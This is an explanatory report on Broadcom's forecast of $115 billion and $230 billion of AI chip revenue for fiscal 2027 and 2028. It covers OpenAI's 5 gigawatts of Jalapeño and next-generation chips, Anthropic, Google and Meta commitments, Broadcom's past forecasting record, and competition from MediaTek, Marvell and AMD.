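# Broadcom's $230 billion AI chip forecast for fiscal 2028 and OpenAI's plan for 5 gigawatts of Jalapeño chips

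## What Broadcom forecast in September 2026

Broadcom is an American company that designs chips and sells software for corporate data centers. On its quarterly earnings call on 2 September 2026, chief executive Hock Tan told analysts to expect about $115 billion of AI semiconductor revenue in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028. This revenue comes from custom AI accelerators (the chips that do the heavy arithmetic in AI systems) and the networking chips that connect them. It was $20 billion in fiscal 2025, when Broadcom's total revenue, including software, was $63.9 billion (Broadcom, 2025). The 2028 forecast for AI chips alone is more than three and a half times that total.

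OpenAI accounts for part of that growth. It developed its first custom chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom to run large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI model behind its chatbot, ChatGPT. Tan told the analysts that Broadcom had "line of sight" to more than 5 gigawatts of XPUs that OpenAI would deploy in 2028, counting both Jalapeño and the chip that follows it, according to StatementDog's bilingual transcript of the call, *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. XPU is Broadcom's name for an accelerator that it develops with and for one customer. The gigawatts measure the electric power that the AI hardware draws. One gigawatt is about the output of a nuclear plant, according to Bloomberg's report in The Star, *Broadcom forecasts explosive AI chip growth* (2026).

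As Tan worded it, the 5 gigawatts cover two generations of chip, Jalapeño and a next-generation chip, but he did not say how much of each. He said the second chip was "approaching" tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory. A Reuters report in The Standard (2026) gives only "over 5 GW for OpenAI" and names no chip. Describing the plan as 5 gigawatts of Jalapeño attributes more to that chip than Tan did, while mentioning only the next-generation chip leaves Jalapeño out.

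### What Broadcom sells

Broadcom has two divisions. One sells infrastructure software, including VMware's programs for running many virtual computers on shared hardware. The other sells semiconductors for data centers, phones, broadband modems and disk drives. In the quarter that ended on 2 August 2026, semiconductors brought in $20.8 billion and software $8.8 billion, as Broadcom (2026) reported in its press release on the day of the call. AI products, which are included in the semiconductor figure, brought in $16.7 billion, or 56% of the company's total revenue.

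Broadcom's *Form 10-K* for fiscal 2025, the annual report it filed with the US securities regulator, lists its AI products. They include XPUs, the Ethernet chips that direct data between machines, the cards that attach a server to the network, and the transceivers and optical parts that carry the data over copper or fiber. They also include racks and complete systems based on XPUs, so for some customers Broadcom's revenue covers assembled hardware as well as chips. That revenue also covers the memory that goes into an XPU. Software is excluded, even software for AI. Broadcom does not necessarily supply the ordinary system memory in an AI server, which Tan said customers have to secure for themselves.

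XPUs made up 73% of AI revenue in the August quarter, or roughly $12.2 billion. Networking made up the rest, about $4.5 billion, and Tan expects it to grow as fast as XPUs over the next few years. Charlie Kawwas, who runs the semiconductor division, said on the call that large AI data center operators who buy no XPUs from Broadcom still use its Tomahawk 6 switch chip. Some networking revenue could therefore hold up even if sales of custom accelerators disappointed. But when an analyst pressed Tan on the totals for 2027 and 2028, he described them as sales to Broadcom's six XPU customers.

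Broadcom does not report AI chip revenue as a separate line in its accounts. The financial tables in its September press release divide revenue only into semiconductors and software, and the AI figure appears in the release only in a quotation from Tan. Broadcom's annual report notes that its networking products can serve both AI and non-AI work. XPUs are easy to classify, but Broadcom itself decides how to count a switch chip that could go into either kind of data center.

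### How a custom accelerator differs from a GPU

The usual alternative to an XPU is a GPU (graphics processing unit), a general-purpose accelerator. Nvidia offers the same GPU to many buyers, so the chip has to handle many kinds of model and both training (teaching a model from data) and inference (running the trained model to produce answers). An XPU is a custom accelerator that has to meet one customer's specifications, so its designers can leave out whatever that customer does not need.

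Jalapeño is specialized for inference, whereas Nvidia's current Rubin GPUs also handle training, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (2026) pointed out. OpenAI (2026) said in its June announcement that it had designed the chip from scratch around the way its own models run: the small programs that carry out their arithmetic, the movement of data in and out of memory, and the traffic between chips. Moving less data lets the hardware spend more of its time near its theoretical top speed, though only test results can show how well Jalapeño does this in practice. Specializing also narrows the chip's range of uses. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported that OpenAI remains highly dependent on Nvidia and other suppliers because it cannot count on Jalapeño to train new models. OpenAI does say that the chip can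 run all LLMs, not just its own.

The customer decides what the chip should be good at and how its main parts fit together, and Broadcom turns that into silicon that a factory can produce. Broadcom supplies ready-made circuit designs, including the high-speed links that move data on and off the chip, and the packaging techniques that join the processor to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked right beside it. Outside manufacturers then make the chips. For Jalapeño, OpenAI designed the accelerator, Broadcom did the silicon implementation and the networking, and Celestica contributed the boards and racks. OpenAI said that it took nine months to get from initial design to tape-out and that its own AI models had sped up parts of the job.

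A chip made to order for one customer has few other possible buyers, although Google's TPU, a custom accelerator developed with Broadcom, also goes to the AI company Anthropic. Broadcom cannot redirect an unwanted XPU to the open market as easily as Nvidia can redirect a GPU, so its forecast depends largely on what six companies will do.

### The figures

The table compares the forecast with earlier results. Earnings per share are on Broadcom's adjusted basis, which excludes costs such as stock-based pay and the amortization of past acquisitions. For the August quarter, Broadcom reported adjusted earnings of $3.32 a share, compared with $2.68 under standard accounting rules. Tan said that Broadcom was on target to exceed $30 a share in fiscal 2028, but he did not say which basis he was using. He probably meant adjusted earnings, because Ji Yoo, the company's head of investor relations, said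 at the start of the call that most comments would refer to adjusted results.

| Period | Ends | AI semiconductor revenue | Adjusted earnings per share | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 | 2 November 2025 | $20 billion | $6.82 | Actual result |
| Third quarter, fiscal 2026 | 2 August 2026 | $16.7 billion | $3.32 | Actual result |
| Fourth quarter, fiscal 2026 | 1 November 2026 | $21.7 billion | No figure | Guidance; quarter over, results not yet out |
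| Fiscal 2026 | 1 November 2026 | $58 billion | No figure | Three quarters of results plus the guidance above |
| Fiscal 2027 | 31 October 2027 | About $115 billion | No figure | Outlook from the call |
| Fiscal 2028 | 29 October 2028 | $230 billion | Over $30 | Outlook from the call |

Tan gave the $20 billion figure for fiscal 2025 on the December 2025 call, according to StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, and Channel Dive reported the same number. It was 65% more than the year before. Subtracting the fourth-quarter guidance from the $58 billion forecast for fiscal 2026 leaves about $36.3 billion, which Broadcom had already earned by August, so that forecast is much safer than the ones for fiscal 2027 and 2028. Broadcom had earlier forecast $56 billion for fiscal 2026 and, according to The Standard, over $100 billion for fiscal 2027, so it raised both forecasts.

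The forecasts for fiscal 2027 and 2028 total $345 billion, which Tan rounded to about $350 billion. In StatementDog's transcript, he then expresses a high degree of confidence that Broadcom "won't ship" $350 billion of AI semiconductors in the next two years. The context requires "will", and the transcript has other similar slips, so "won't" is best read as an error of speech or transcription.

### What had shipped and what was planned

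Tan said that Broadcom shipped Jalapeño in the quarter that ended on 2 August. He gave no quantity, but his wording suggests that it was modest. He said Broadcom had delivered one generation of Google's TPU "in high volume" and begun "production shipments" of the next, but he said only that it had shipped Jalapeño. On 24 June, OpenAI was still describing engineering samples running in the lab. Two months later, OpenAI told Axios that it expected a limited number of Jalapeño-based systems to be installed in 2026, with more capacity in 2027.

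Broadcom expected to keep shipping Jalapeño through the autumn. Tan said the "planned deployment of 1.3 gigawatts" for 2027 was on track. The plan for 2028 was over 5 gigawatts, and a third generation of the chip was in development.

OpenAI's 5 gigawatts are better read as new capacity in 2028 than as a running total that includes the 1.3 gigawatts from the year before. Tan called Anthropic's figure for 2028 "incremental" and did not repeat the word for OpenAI. But Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, then added up the customers' plans on the call, counting OpenAI's 5 gigawatts as new capacity for 2028, and Tan told him he was right to add them that way.

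Shipping a chip also differs from deploying it, which means running it in a finished building with power. Tan said that whether customers would get chips into service on time was "always very much in our mind" when Broadcom set its outlook.

### How firm the numbers are

Tan and the chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, gave the figures for fiscal 2027 and 2028 aloud, and neither figure is in the press release. The release gives guidance for only one quarter, with total revenue of about $34.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of about 66%. It also quotes Tan as expecting $21.7 billion from AI in that quarter. Broadcom warned that even that quarter's results "will vary from the guidance and the variations may be material".

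The outlook is a forward-looking statement under US securities law, and Broadcom could miss it by a wide margin without breaking a legally enforceable promise. Under the law's safe harbor, investors who sue over a failed projection generally lose if the company identified it as a projection and included meaningful warnings. For a spoken projection, executives may refer listeners to a written document that contains the warnings, as Yoo did at the start of the call. The press release has a full page of warnings, and several bear directly on the $230 billion, including the loss of significant customers, changes in the timing and volume of their demand, mistakes in estimating that demand, and dependence on a small number of suppliers.

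Tan uses "line of sight" for business that he expects and can trace to customers' plans. The phrase has no legal meaning and does not by itself mean a signed order. Patrick Moorhead, who heads the analyst firm Moor Insights & Strategy, went further when he told Reuters that the gigawatts were "committed capacity, not aspiration". Tan called the forecast a "carefully structured outlook" based on the data center sites that customers would have ready in 2028 and on Broadcom's supply of wafers, memory and substrates (the layered boards inside a chip package). He said Broadcom had secured the supply to meet the forecast, but customers could still take less.

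Thuener said that the company was giving the figures to show the trajectory of growth and did not intend to update them every quarter. Investors could therefore infer little from an unchanged forecast in a later quarter. Tan said that Broadcom would raise its outlook if it could get more out of its supply chain.

### Fiscal years and the next results

Broadcom's financial year ends on the Sunday closest to 31 October, and the company names each year after the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2028 therefore runs from 1 November 2027 to 29 October 2028. Its first two months fall in calendar 2027, and sales in November and December 2028 will count toward fiscal 2029.

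Tan forecast the $230 billion for fiscal 2028, but said only "in 2028" when he spoke of OpenAI's 5 gigawatts. Later in the call he reminded Rasgon that "we're talking about fiscal years", and neither executive corrected another analyst, Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen, when he placed OpenAI's 5 gigawatts in fiscal 2028. This suggests that Tan meant the fiscal year for both, though nobody on the call confirmed it. If he meant the calendar year for OpenAI, some of its chips could arrive too late to count toward the $230 billion.

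Broadcom plans to publish its fourth-quarter and full-year results for fiscal 2026 on Wednesday, 9 December 2026, after the US stock market closes. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Shares Close at $327.08 Ahead of Dec. 9 Results* (2026) gave the same date on 1 December. *Wochenvorschau KW 50* (2026), a German preview of the week's market events, still listed the results as of 4 December.

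## Why Broadcom and its supporters call the forecast conservative

Tan defends the forecast mainly by saying that customers want more than it allows for. On the September call, he said that demand for fiscal 2027 "actually exceeds this outlook" of $115 billion and that Broadcom was working to get more supply. He added that the same thinking lay behind the $230 billion forecast for fiscal 2028. "To be honest, we try to be conservative," he told Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley, after joking that analysts always take his number and come back with a bigger one.

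Tan said Broadcom cuts down customers' requests before making a forecast. A customer requests computing capacity in chips or sometimes in whole racks. Broadcom then reviews the customer's sites to see how much land, power and finished building space will be ready, and when. These construction projects have long lead times, and Tan said Broadcom checks them "before we actually believe it will happen".

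On the call, Rasgon put the customers' plans at roughly 10 gigawatts for 2027 and 20 for 2028. Tan agreed that the six customers wanted about 30 gigawatts over the two years, but said Broadcom had judged that "somewhat less" would go into service in that time. According to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*, a trade-press report of the call, he said Broadcom could ship its $350 billion of AI chips even if customers did not deploy all 30 gigawatts in that time. Broadcom could therefore still meet its forecast if some sites opened late. Tan did not say how much less Broadcom expected. The amount depends on what Broadcom earns per gigawatt, and he and Rasgon gave very different figures for that.

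CRN also quotes Tan as saying "We can ship significantly more". He probably meant that customers would take more chips if they could get them, not that Broadcom had chips to spare, because the word "demand" comes just before the quote in StatementDog's fuller version. That reading also fits his promise to raise the forecast if supply grew.

According to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, Tan argued on the June call that six customers would need so much hardware because businesses and consumers get most of their AI from the few companies that develop the leading models. A bank that starts using AI, for example, usually pays for access to one of those models instead of buying its own accelerators. Growth in AI use almost anywhere therefore raises demand from the same few chip buyers, and Tan agreed with an analyst that business use might still be at an early stage. He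 also says that an XPU runs its customer's models at least as well as a GPU for less than half the cost. If he is right about the cost, these buyers have a strong reason to move more of their spending to Broadcom, but the claim comes from the company selling the chips.

### What the customers have agreed to

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, matters most to the forecast. Tan expects it to become Broadcom's largest XPU customer in 2027 and remain so in 2028. Broadcom is supplying it with 1 gigawatt of Ironwood, the seventh generation of Google's TPU, in 2026. Tan expects Anthropic to deploy another 5 gigawatts of next-generation TPUs in 2027 and a further 10 gigawatts in 2028.

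The evidence is strongest for 2026, because Anthropic has placed orders. In December 2025 Tan said Anthropic had ordered $10 billion of Ironwood racks and then another $11 billion for delivery in late 2026, according to AlphaStreet's *Broadcom Inc (AVGO) Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). The research group Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's partners have also secured debt to fund leases of more than 1 gigawatt of TPU systems. But firm orders can change. In December Tan described the deal as a "system sale", meaning complete racks, and by June he was telling analysts "It's all chips". He did not say how the change affected the $21 billion.

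Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator on 6 April 2026, disclosed an agreement that gives Anthropic access to about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity through Broadcom, beginning in 2027. How much Anthropic uses "is dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success". Anthropic (2026) confirmed the same day that it had signed with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" that it expected to start coming online in 2027. Tom's Hardware pointed out that this capacity is in addition to the 1 gigawatt for 2026.

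Broadcom's filing gives 3.5 gigawatts for Anthropic, whereas Tan now says 5. One possible explanation is that Anthropic committed to 5 gigawatts in total but will get only 3.5 through Broadcom, since the filing describes the 3.5 as part of a larger commitment. Tan did not explain the difference on either call. His timeline also became more ambitious. In June he said Anthropic would have access to the 5 gigawatts "beginning in 2027", which would allow some to arrive later. In September he expected Anthropic to deploy all 5 in 2027.

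The 10 gigawatts for 2028 are Broadcom's expectation. Tan said he had "clear line of sight" to them and did not mention a contract. Anthropic's registration statement for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October 2026, shows that the company has made very large commitments, but not whether the 10 gigawatts are under contract. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviewed the attached contracts, which include a lease under which an Anthropic subsidiary rents equipment from Broadcom and an agreement that lets Anthropic cover up to $42 billion of the fees with notes instead of cash. The filing therefore confirms that Anthropic has a signed contract for Broadcom hardware. Anthropic blacked out the price of each pod of chips, so readers cannot work out how much capacity the money buys.

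*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion. Anthropic pays only as Google delivers the capacity, but it must pay whether or not it uses that capacity, which makes this commitment firmer than the one in Broadcom's April filing. Broadcom should receive some of the money indirectly because it supplies TPUs to Google. Anthropic made similar commitments to Amazon ($110 billion) and Microsoft ($44.9 billion), but Broadcom has not named either company as an XPU customer.

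Other counts of Anthropic's commitments run higher:

- Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, counted about $321.4 billion of leases that Anthropic had signed by 30 June but that had not yet started.
- Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave that figure for the company's planned spending.
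- Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, put its contracts for TPUs and GPUs at $800 billion.

These totals measure different things and may include some of the same contracts, so they can't simply be added together. Each is far larger than the $8.9 billion that Downing says Anthropic's computing cost in the first half of 2026. They make Tan's expectation of rapid growth more believable, but they don't confirm 10 gigawatts of Broadcom chips in 2028, because they are in dollars and some of the money will go to other suppliers.

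Broadcom has two signed agreements with Google, both disclosed in the April filing. One is to develop and supply future generations of the TPU, and the other is to supply networking and other components for Google's AI racks until as late as 2031. The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google's custom AI chips* (2026). Tan said in September that Broadcom was "planning to deliver" tens of billions of dollars' worth of TPUs a year over the next several years. In June he had said that Google's commitment was for a "very substantial dollar amount". Google therefore seems to have promised a minimum, but the amount is not public.

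Tan accepts that Google will also buy from others. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, is already working on a version of the eighth-generation TPU. Tan argues that Broadcom will keep its place because it gets chips into production faster. He said Broadcom's version was shipping ahead of MediaTek's, even though MediaTek had started earlier. Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked why Google was not taking more chips when it keeps saying it is short of supply. Tan did not answer and talked about Anthropic and OpenAI instead.

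Meta is developing several generations of its MTIA accelerator with Broadcom, and Tan expects it to deploy 3 gigawatts through the end of 2028. In June he said that Meta had ordered the first gigawatt, including networking, with deliveries to start in the second half of 2027. He reported no orders for the other 2 gigawatts. In September he added that Broadcom would begin production shipments of an MTIA chip that autumn and deliver three generations of MTIA by the end of 2027. All of these details come from Broadcom.

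Broadcom has not named its other two customers, so outsiders cannot ask them to confirm their plans. Tan said in June that they had placed orders worth $6 billion and that shipments would begin in late 2026 and speed up in 2027. Purchase orders are better evidence than a stated plan, but $6 billion is less than 2% of the $345 billion Broadcom forecasts for the two years. In September Tan gave no gigawatt figure for either customer. He said four of the six customers would be "huge", presumably the four he had named.

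Moorhead's description of the gigawatts as committed therefore fits only some of them. Anthropic's 3.5 gigawatts, Meta's first gigawatt and the 1.3 gigawatts that OpenAI is contractually committed to deploy in 2027 add up to 5.8, or about a fifth of the 30 that customers plan. Google's commitment would raise that share, but Broadcom states it in dollars rather than gigawatts. The gap between planned and committed capacity is widest in 2028, when Anthropic's 10 gigawatts and OpenAI's 5 make up about three-quarters of the planned capacity.

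### Bookings and backlog

Orders are another way to check Tan's claim about demand. In the quarter that ended in early May 2026, Broadcom received more than $30 billion in new orders for AI semiconductors and shipped $10.8 billion worth, so new orders were almost three times shipments.

Some of that gap reflects when customers order as well as how much they want. Moore asked in June why bookings were so high compared with revenue, and Tan replied that customers had learned to order early. They need time to line up wafers, memory, electricity and buildings, so many orders were "not for immediate delivery". He said Broadcom could now see demand into 2028, compared with roughly 2027 three months earlier. Early orders make a long forecast easier to defend, but they also make one quarter's bookings a poor guide to the next, because a customer that has already ordered for 2028 does not need to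 order for that year again.

A backlog figure for fiscal 2028 would be the most direct support Broadcom could offer for its forecast, but the company has not disclosed how much of the $230 billion is already on order. Harlan Sur of JPMorgan asked Tan in June whether the AI backlog for the next 18 months had reached $200 billion. Tan answered by repeating that revenue in fiscal 2027 would exceed $100 billion. In September neither he nor Thuener gave a figure for AI bookings or backlog.

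### How earlier forecasts turned out

Broadcom's supporters can point out that the AI revenue forecasts it has made over the past two years have repeatedly been too low, or look likely to be.

| Date | What Broadcom said | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Customers will spend $60–90 billion on XPUs and networking in fiscal 2027 | Broadcom forecasts $115 billion for its own sales that year |
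| Mid-2025 | AI revenue may grow 60–70% in fiscal 2026 | Broadcom expects growth of 186% |
| December 2025 | Backlog of $73 billion to ship over 18 months | Broadcom expects $58 billion of AI revenue in the first 12 months |
| March 2026 | AI revenue of over $100 billion in fiscal 2027 | Broadcom raised this to about $115 billion; the year began in November 2026 |
| June 2026 | AI revenue of $16 billion in the August quarter | Actual result of $16.7 billion |
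| June 2026 | AI revenue of $56 billion in fiscal 2026 | Broadcom raised this to $58 billion; results due on 9 December |

The December 2024 figure is an estimate of market size, though people sometimes take it for a revenue forecast. CRN's *Hyperscalers’ AI Chip Bets Drive Broadcom Bullet Train To $1 Trillion Valuation* quotes Tan describing it as a "serviceable addressable market", meaning everything that customers might spend on the kinds of product Broadcom sells. He expected Broadcom to win a leading share of that market. Broadcom's own forecast for fiscal 2027 is now larger than the top of the range he gave for the whole market, partly because the company has more customers. In 2024 it had three large ones and was trying to win two more, and now it has six.

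Tan's guess for fiscal 2026 was far too low. In December 2025, he recalled saying six months earlier that AI revenue might grow by 60% or 70% in fiscal 2026. That would have raised it from $20 billion in fiscal 2025 to between $32 billion and $34 billion. Broadcom had already passed that range by August 2026, with a quarter still to go.

Broadcom CEO Hock Tan called the $73 billion backlog a "minimum" for the following six quarters and expected more orders to arrive in time to ship. If the fourth quarter of fiscal 2026 matches Broadcom's guidance, only about $15 billion of that total will be left for the last two quarters, less than the company expected to sell in the fourth quarter alone. Exceeding $73 billion would not prove that every order in the original backlog went ahead, because the revenue also includes later orders, which could replace any that were lost.

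Most rows of the table compare one forecast with another. Only the August quarter row compares a forecast with published results, which beat Broadcom's guidance by about 4%. Broadcom also beat its outlook the quarter before. The increase in the fiscal 2026 forecast was similarly small and came when only one quarter of the year remained. These figures suggest that Broadcom is good at estimating what it will ship over the next few months and sets its guidance slightly low.

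Forecasting two years ahead is different from forecasting the next quarter. Tan said in December 2025 that Broadcom's products take six months to a year to deliver after a customer orders them, so for a quarterly forecast the company already holds most of the orders and mainly has to judge how fast it can fill them. Fiscal 2028 begins 14 months after the September call and ends almost 26 months after it. Customers are ordering earlier than they used to, but at normal lead times they would not yet have placed most of their orders for that year. They can still change their plans, run short of money or choose another supplier, and a good record of filling existing orders is little help in judging those risks.

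All of these forecasts also date from a boom. Tan guessed too low because demand kept growing faster than he expected, but his forecasts could still prove too high if demand fell. The OpenAI schedule has already slipped. OpenAI and Broadcom first planned their 10 gigawatts for 2026 to 2029, but by December 2025 Tan was saying "more like" 2027 to 2029. The sums are also larger now, with Broadcom expecting to add $115 billion of AI revenue between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2028, almost six times its total AI revenue in fiscal 2025.

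Tan's record suggests that he does not routinely promise more than Broadcom can deliver. If he has left the same kind of margin in the fiscal 2028 forecast, Broadcom could lose part of a customer's order and still reach $230 billion.

### Analysts who share the view

CRN reported that the forecast "appeared conservative to some analysts on the call" but did not name them. Others had argued before September that Broadcom's AI business could become very large.

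Daniel Newman of the research firm Futurum expected the whole AI chip market to grow by about $1 trillion a year within the next few years, with custom chips making up 25% to 30% of it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom’s stock falls despite another crushing earnings and revenue beat* (2025). SiliconANGLE added that Broadcom was likely to sell 70% to 80% of all custom chips. If Newman meant a market of $1 trillion a year, Broadcom's custom chip sales would be $175 billion to $240 billion. Custom chips (XPUs) now make up 73% of Broadcom's AI revenue. At that share, they would account for about $168 billion of the $230 billion forecast, just below that range.

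On these assumptions the forecast looks slightly cautious, but they are all round guesses, and a smaller market would reverse the result. Newman also said Broadcom had to keep growing its AI business by 50% to 55% to support its share price. The September forecast implies growth at about twice that rate for two consecutive years.

The investment research firm Morningstar gives a fuller argument in *Broadcom*, a note it published after OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño in June 2026 and before the September forecast. Its analysts expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to drive "immense growth" through 2028. They thought investors worried too much about MediaTek, because large buyers naturally want a second supplier and Broadcom has better technology. They expected Broadcom to keep most of the TPU business for at least five years, and custom chips to reach 25% of AI computing by taking share from Nvidia's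 GPUs. They valued Broadcom's shares at $650 each. The shares traded at about $360 after the September call, according to CRN, so investors as a whole were much less optimistic.

Morningstar described Broadcom's June guidance for fiscal 2027, which was more than $100 billion, as "conservatism, not weakness". Its own forecast for that year was $125 billion, still $10 billion above the figure Broadcom gave in September. For 2028, Morningstar forecast $200 billion and saw room for more if Broadcom delivered all 20 gigawatts planned for Anthropic and OpenAI. Broadcom's $230 billion forecast for fiscal 2028 is 15% higher than Morningstar's $200 billion, so it was not conservative by that summer estimate.

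## Why others doubt the forecast

Doubt about the forecast is clearer in Broadcom's share price than in outright predictions that the company will miss it. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* that the shares fell almost 2% on the evening of the September call. That left them up 6% for the year, half the gain of the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The Standard attributed the shares' weak year to concerns about AI spending and growing competition.

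The fall that evening is poor evidence of what investors thought about 2028. Wheatley blamed Broadcom's revenue guidance for the next quarter, which was slightly below the $35.03 billion analysts expected. Moorhead told Reuters that the planned gigawatts closed "most of the gap to what the market wanted", so some investors may have hoped for a bigger forecast.

Broadcom's share price since then suggests more doubt. At the start of December the shares traded at $327.08, about 11 times the $30 a share that Tan expects the company to earn in fiscal 2028. Investors who believed in those earnings and expected them to last would probably pay more for a company that plans to double its AI revenue two years in a row.

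Two columnists at the financial website 24/7 Wall St. have raised doubts. In August, Ehsan (2026) cited Google's deal with another chip designer in *Broadcom Shareholders Should Be Paying Attention to What Just Happened With Marvell* as a case of a big buyer wanting more than one partner. In October, Sirois (2026) wrote in *Broadcom's $63B Anthropic Deal Could Be The One* that a $63 billion financing deal had given Broadcom a customer with money to spend, but that Wall Street was still waiting to see whether Broadcom could deliver. Analysts raised similar points on the September call, though asking about a risk does not mean they expect it.

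### Dependence on two AI labs

Anthropic and OpenAI plan 6.3 gigawatts for 2027 and 15 gigawatts for 2028. By Rasgon's count, their increase makes up 8.7 of the roughly 10 gigawatts of growth across all customers between the two years. Google, Meta and the two unnamed customers account for the rest.

A change of plan at either lab could move the total by tens of billions of dollars. Rasgon calculated that Broadcom's forecast implies $11 billion to $12 billion of revenue per gigawatt. At that rate, if OpenAI took half of its 5 gigawatts and postponed the rest until after October 2028, Broadcom's fiscal 2028 revenue would fall about $28 billion to $30 billion short, roughly an eighth of the $230 billion. Tan's figure of $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt would put the shortfall at $50 billion to $75 billion.

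Broadcom has some protection against this because it set its forecast below what customers say they want. If OpenAI cut its order early enough, Broadcom could probably use some of the wafers and memory for another customer's chips. Broadcom would have a much harder time finding another buyer for finished Jalapeño chips.

Broadcom supplies both OpenAI and Anthropic, so rivalry between them also helps it. If OpenAI lost users to Anthropic, Anthropic would need more computing power. The greater danger is a problem that hurts both labs at once, such as weaker demand for AI or investors becoming less willing to fund it.

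In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Broadcom's largest expected customer, Anthropic, published an essay proposing that the AI industry deliberately slow its progress. According to Insider Monkey's *Our Targets Haven’t Changed*, Tan responded to the resulting scare by saying that Broadcom's targets were the same as before. Slower progress could reduce the amount of new capacity that AI labs need, though it would not necessarily mean fewer chips, because the labs would still have to run the models they already sell.

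Tan sees the small number of customers as an advantage. After listing the shortages that can each delay a data center, he told Jim Schneider of Goldman Sachs that he was "so glad we have only six customers to deal with". With so few, Broadcom can look closely at each customer's sites and schedule, which should make its forecast more accurate. But Broadcom will still lose a large part of its revenue if one of the two labs changes its plans.

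### Google's other chip designers

Google already has a second supplier for its TPUs, MediaTek. MediaTek's first AI accelerator began shipping in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *MediaTek Expects US$2.5 Billion From First AI Accelerator Program in Q4 2026* (2026). The chip appears to be the v8t, the version of the eighth-generation TPU that Tan compared with Broadcom's 8i. MediaTek's chief executive, Rick Tsai, expects the program to bring in $2.5 billion in the fourth quarter and about $16 billion in 2027. The fourth-quarter figure is about a fifth of what Broadcom earned from XPUs in the August quarter.

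Tsai said that $16 billion would be roughly 20% of the market for custom AI accelerators, which implies a total market of about $80 billion. That share is the top of the 15% to 20% range that MediaTek was aiming for by August, according to Liu (2026) in *MediaTek widens ASIC services as market share surges*. Broadcom expects to sell more than $80 billion by itself, with XPUs bringing in about $84 billion in fiscal 2027 if they keep their 73% share of its AI revenue. The two companies may be measuring different things, since Broadcom's XPU revenue includes expensive memory. If they are measuring the same thing, Tsai expects much lower sales for Broadcom than Tan does.

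Marvell, another American designer of custom chips, joined Google's suppliers in August. It will develop several kinds of chip for Google, including accelerators for inference, the same task Broadcom's 8i is designed for. Marvell gave Google a warrant, a right to buy shares at a set price, for a stake worth about $12.18 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Marvell gives Google option to buy US$12.2 billion stake* (2026). Google can now profit if Marvell does well. Broadcom's shares fell more than 3% before the market opened that day, even though its own agreement with Google runs to 2031.

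On the September call, Tan said that competitors would struggle to match Broadcom's designs for high-speed links, memory integration and packaging. He also said Broadcom does not have to redo its TPU designs after sending them to the factory, and he pointed to the 8i's lead over MediaTek's version.

The dates support him, but Broadcom's lead was short. Broadcom began production shipments of the 8i between early May and 2 August, and MediaTek's first shipments followed in September. If MediaTek's program is the v8t, Broadcom was ahead by one to five months.

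Its lead may last into the next generation. In October, EconoTimes' *MediaTek-Linked Google TPU v9 Project May Ship in First Quarter of 2028* (2026) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper report that design revisions had caused delays and that MediaTek would first send the chip to the factory in January 2027. *MediaTek pins second ASIC project and customer to 2028* (Liu, 2026) reports that MediaTek told investors its main customer's second-generation chip remained on track for mass production in the first quarter of 2028. Both accounts give the same quarter for the chip's arrival, though they disagree about whether the project is late. On that schedule, MediaTek would have seven to ten months to sell the chip before Broadcom's fiscal 2028 ends. MediaTek also expects revenue from a second customer in 2028.

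Tan's reply gives Google good reasons to keep using Broadcom but none to stop using other suppliers. A second supplier can still win orders if it arrives a few months late, and having one helps Google bargain over price. This may cost Broadcom little in 2027, because demand exceeds supply and MediaTek's sales that year will probably mostly add to Broadcom's. By 2028 supply may have caught up, which would give Google more freedom to choose between them.

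Competition at Google could also affect Anthropic's orders. Insider Monkey's *Broadcom (AVGO) Faces Google Chip Risks* contrasted the risks at Google with a $40 billion opportunity that the financial group Macquarie saw at Anthropic. But the chips Broadcom supplies for Anthropic are also TPUs. Anthropic gets some of its TPU capacity directly from Google, which may be able to provide it with MediaTek's chips as well as Broadcom's. The capacity Anthropic gets through Broadcom is less exposed to competition from MediaTek.

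### OpenAI's and Anthropic's other suppliers

In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, according to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026). OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it deploys the GPUs, which gives it an extra reason to complete the AMD deployment.

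AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in November that volume shipments of the MI455X GPU had begun in the third quarter, as 杨 (2026) reported in *AMD苏姿丰：预计Helios机柜的交付将在四季度放量*. The first of AMD's Helios racks, which each hold 72 of these GPUs, were already running at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, three of Broadcom's four named XPU customers.

Later that month OpenAI agreed to rent 457 megawatts of MI455X capacity for six years from TensorWave, a cloud company in Las Vegas. Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reported that the first capacity should come online in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028. The deal falls under the AMD partnership, but Nexithon Technologies noted that the companies had not disclosed whether it counts toward the partnership's 6 gigawatts. If it does, it covers about 8% of that total. Broadcom's rivals also depend on unfinished data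 centers. TensorWave has only 35 megawatts installed today, so it must grow about thirteenfold in little more than a year.

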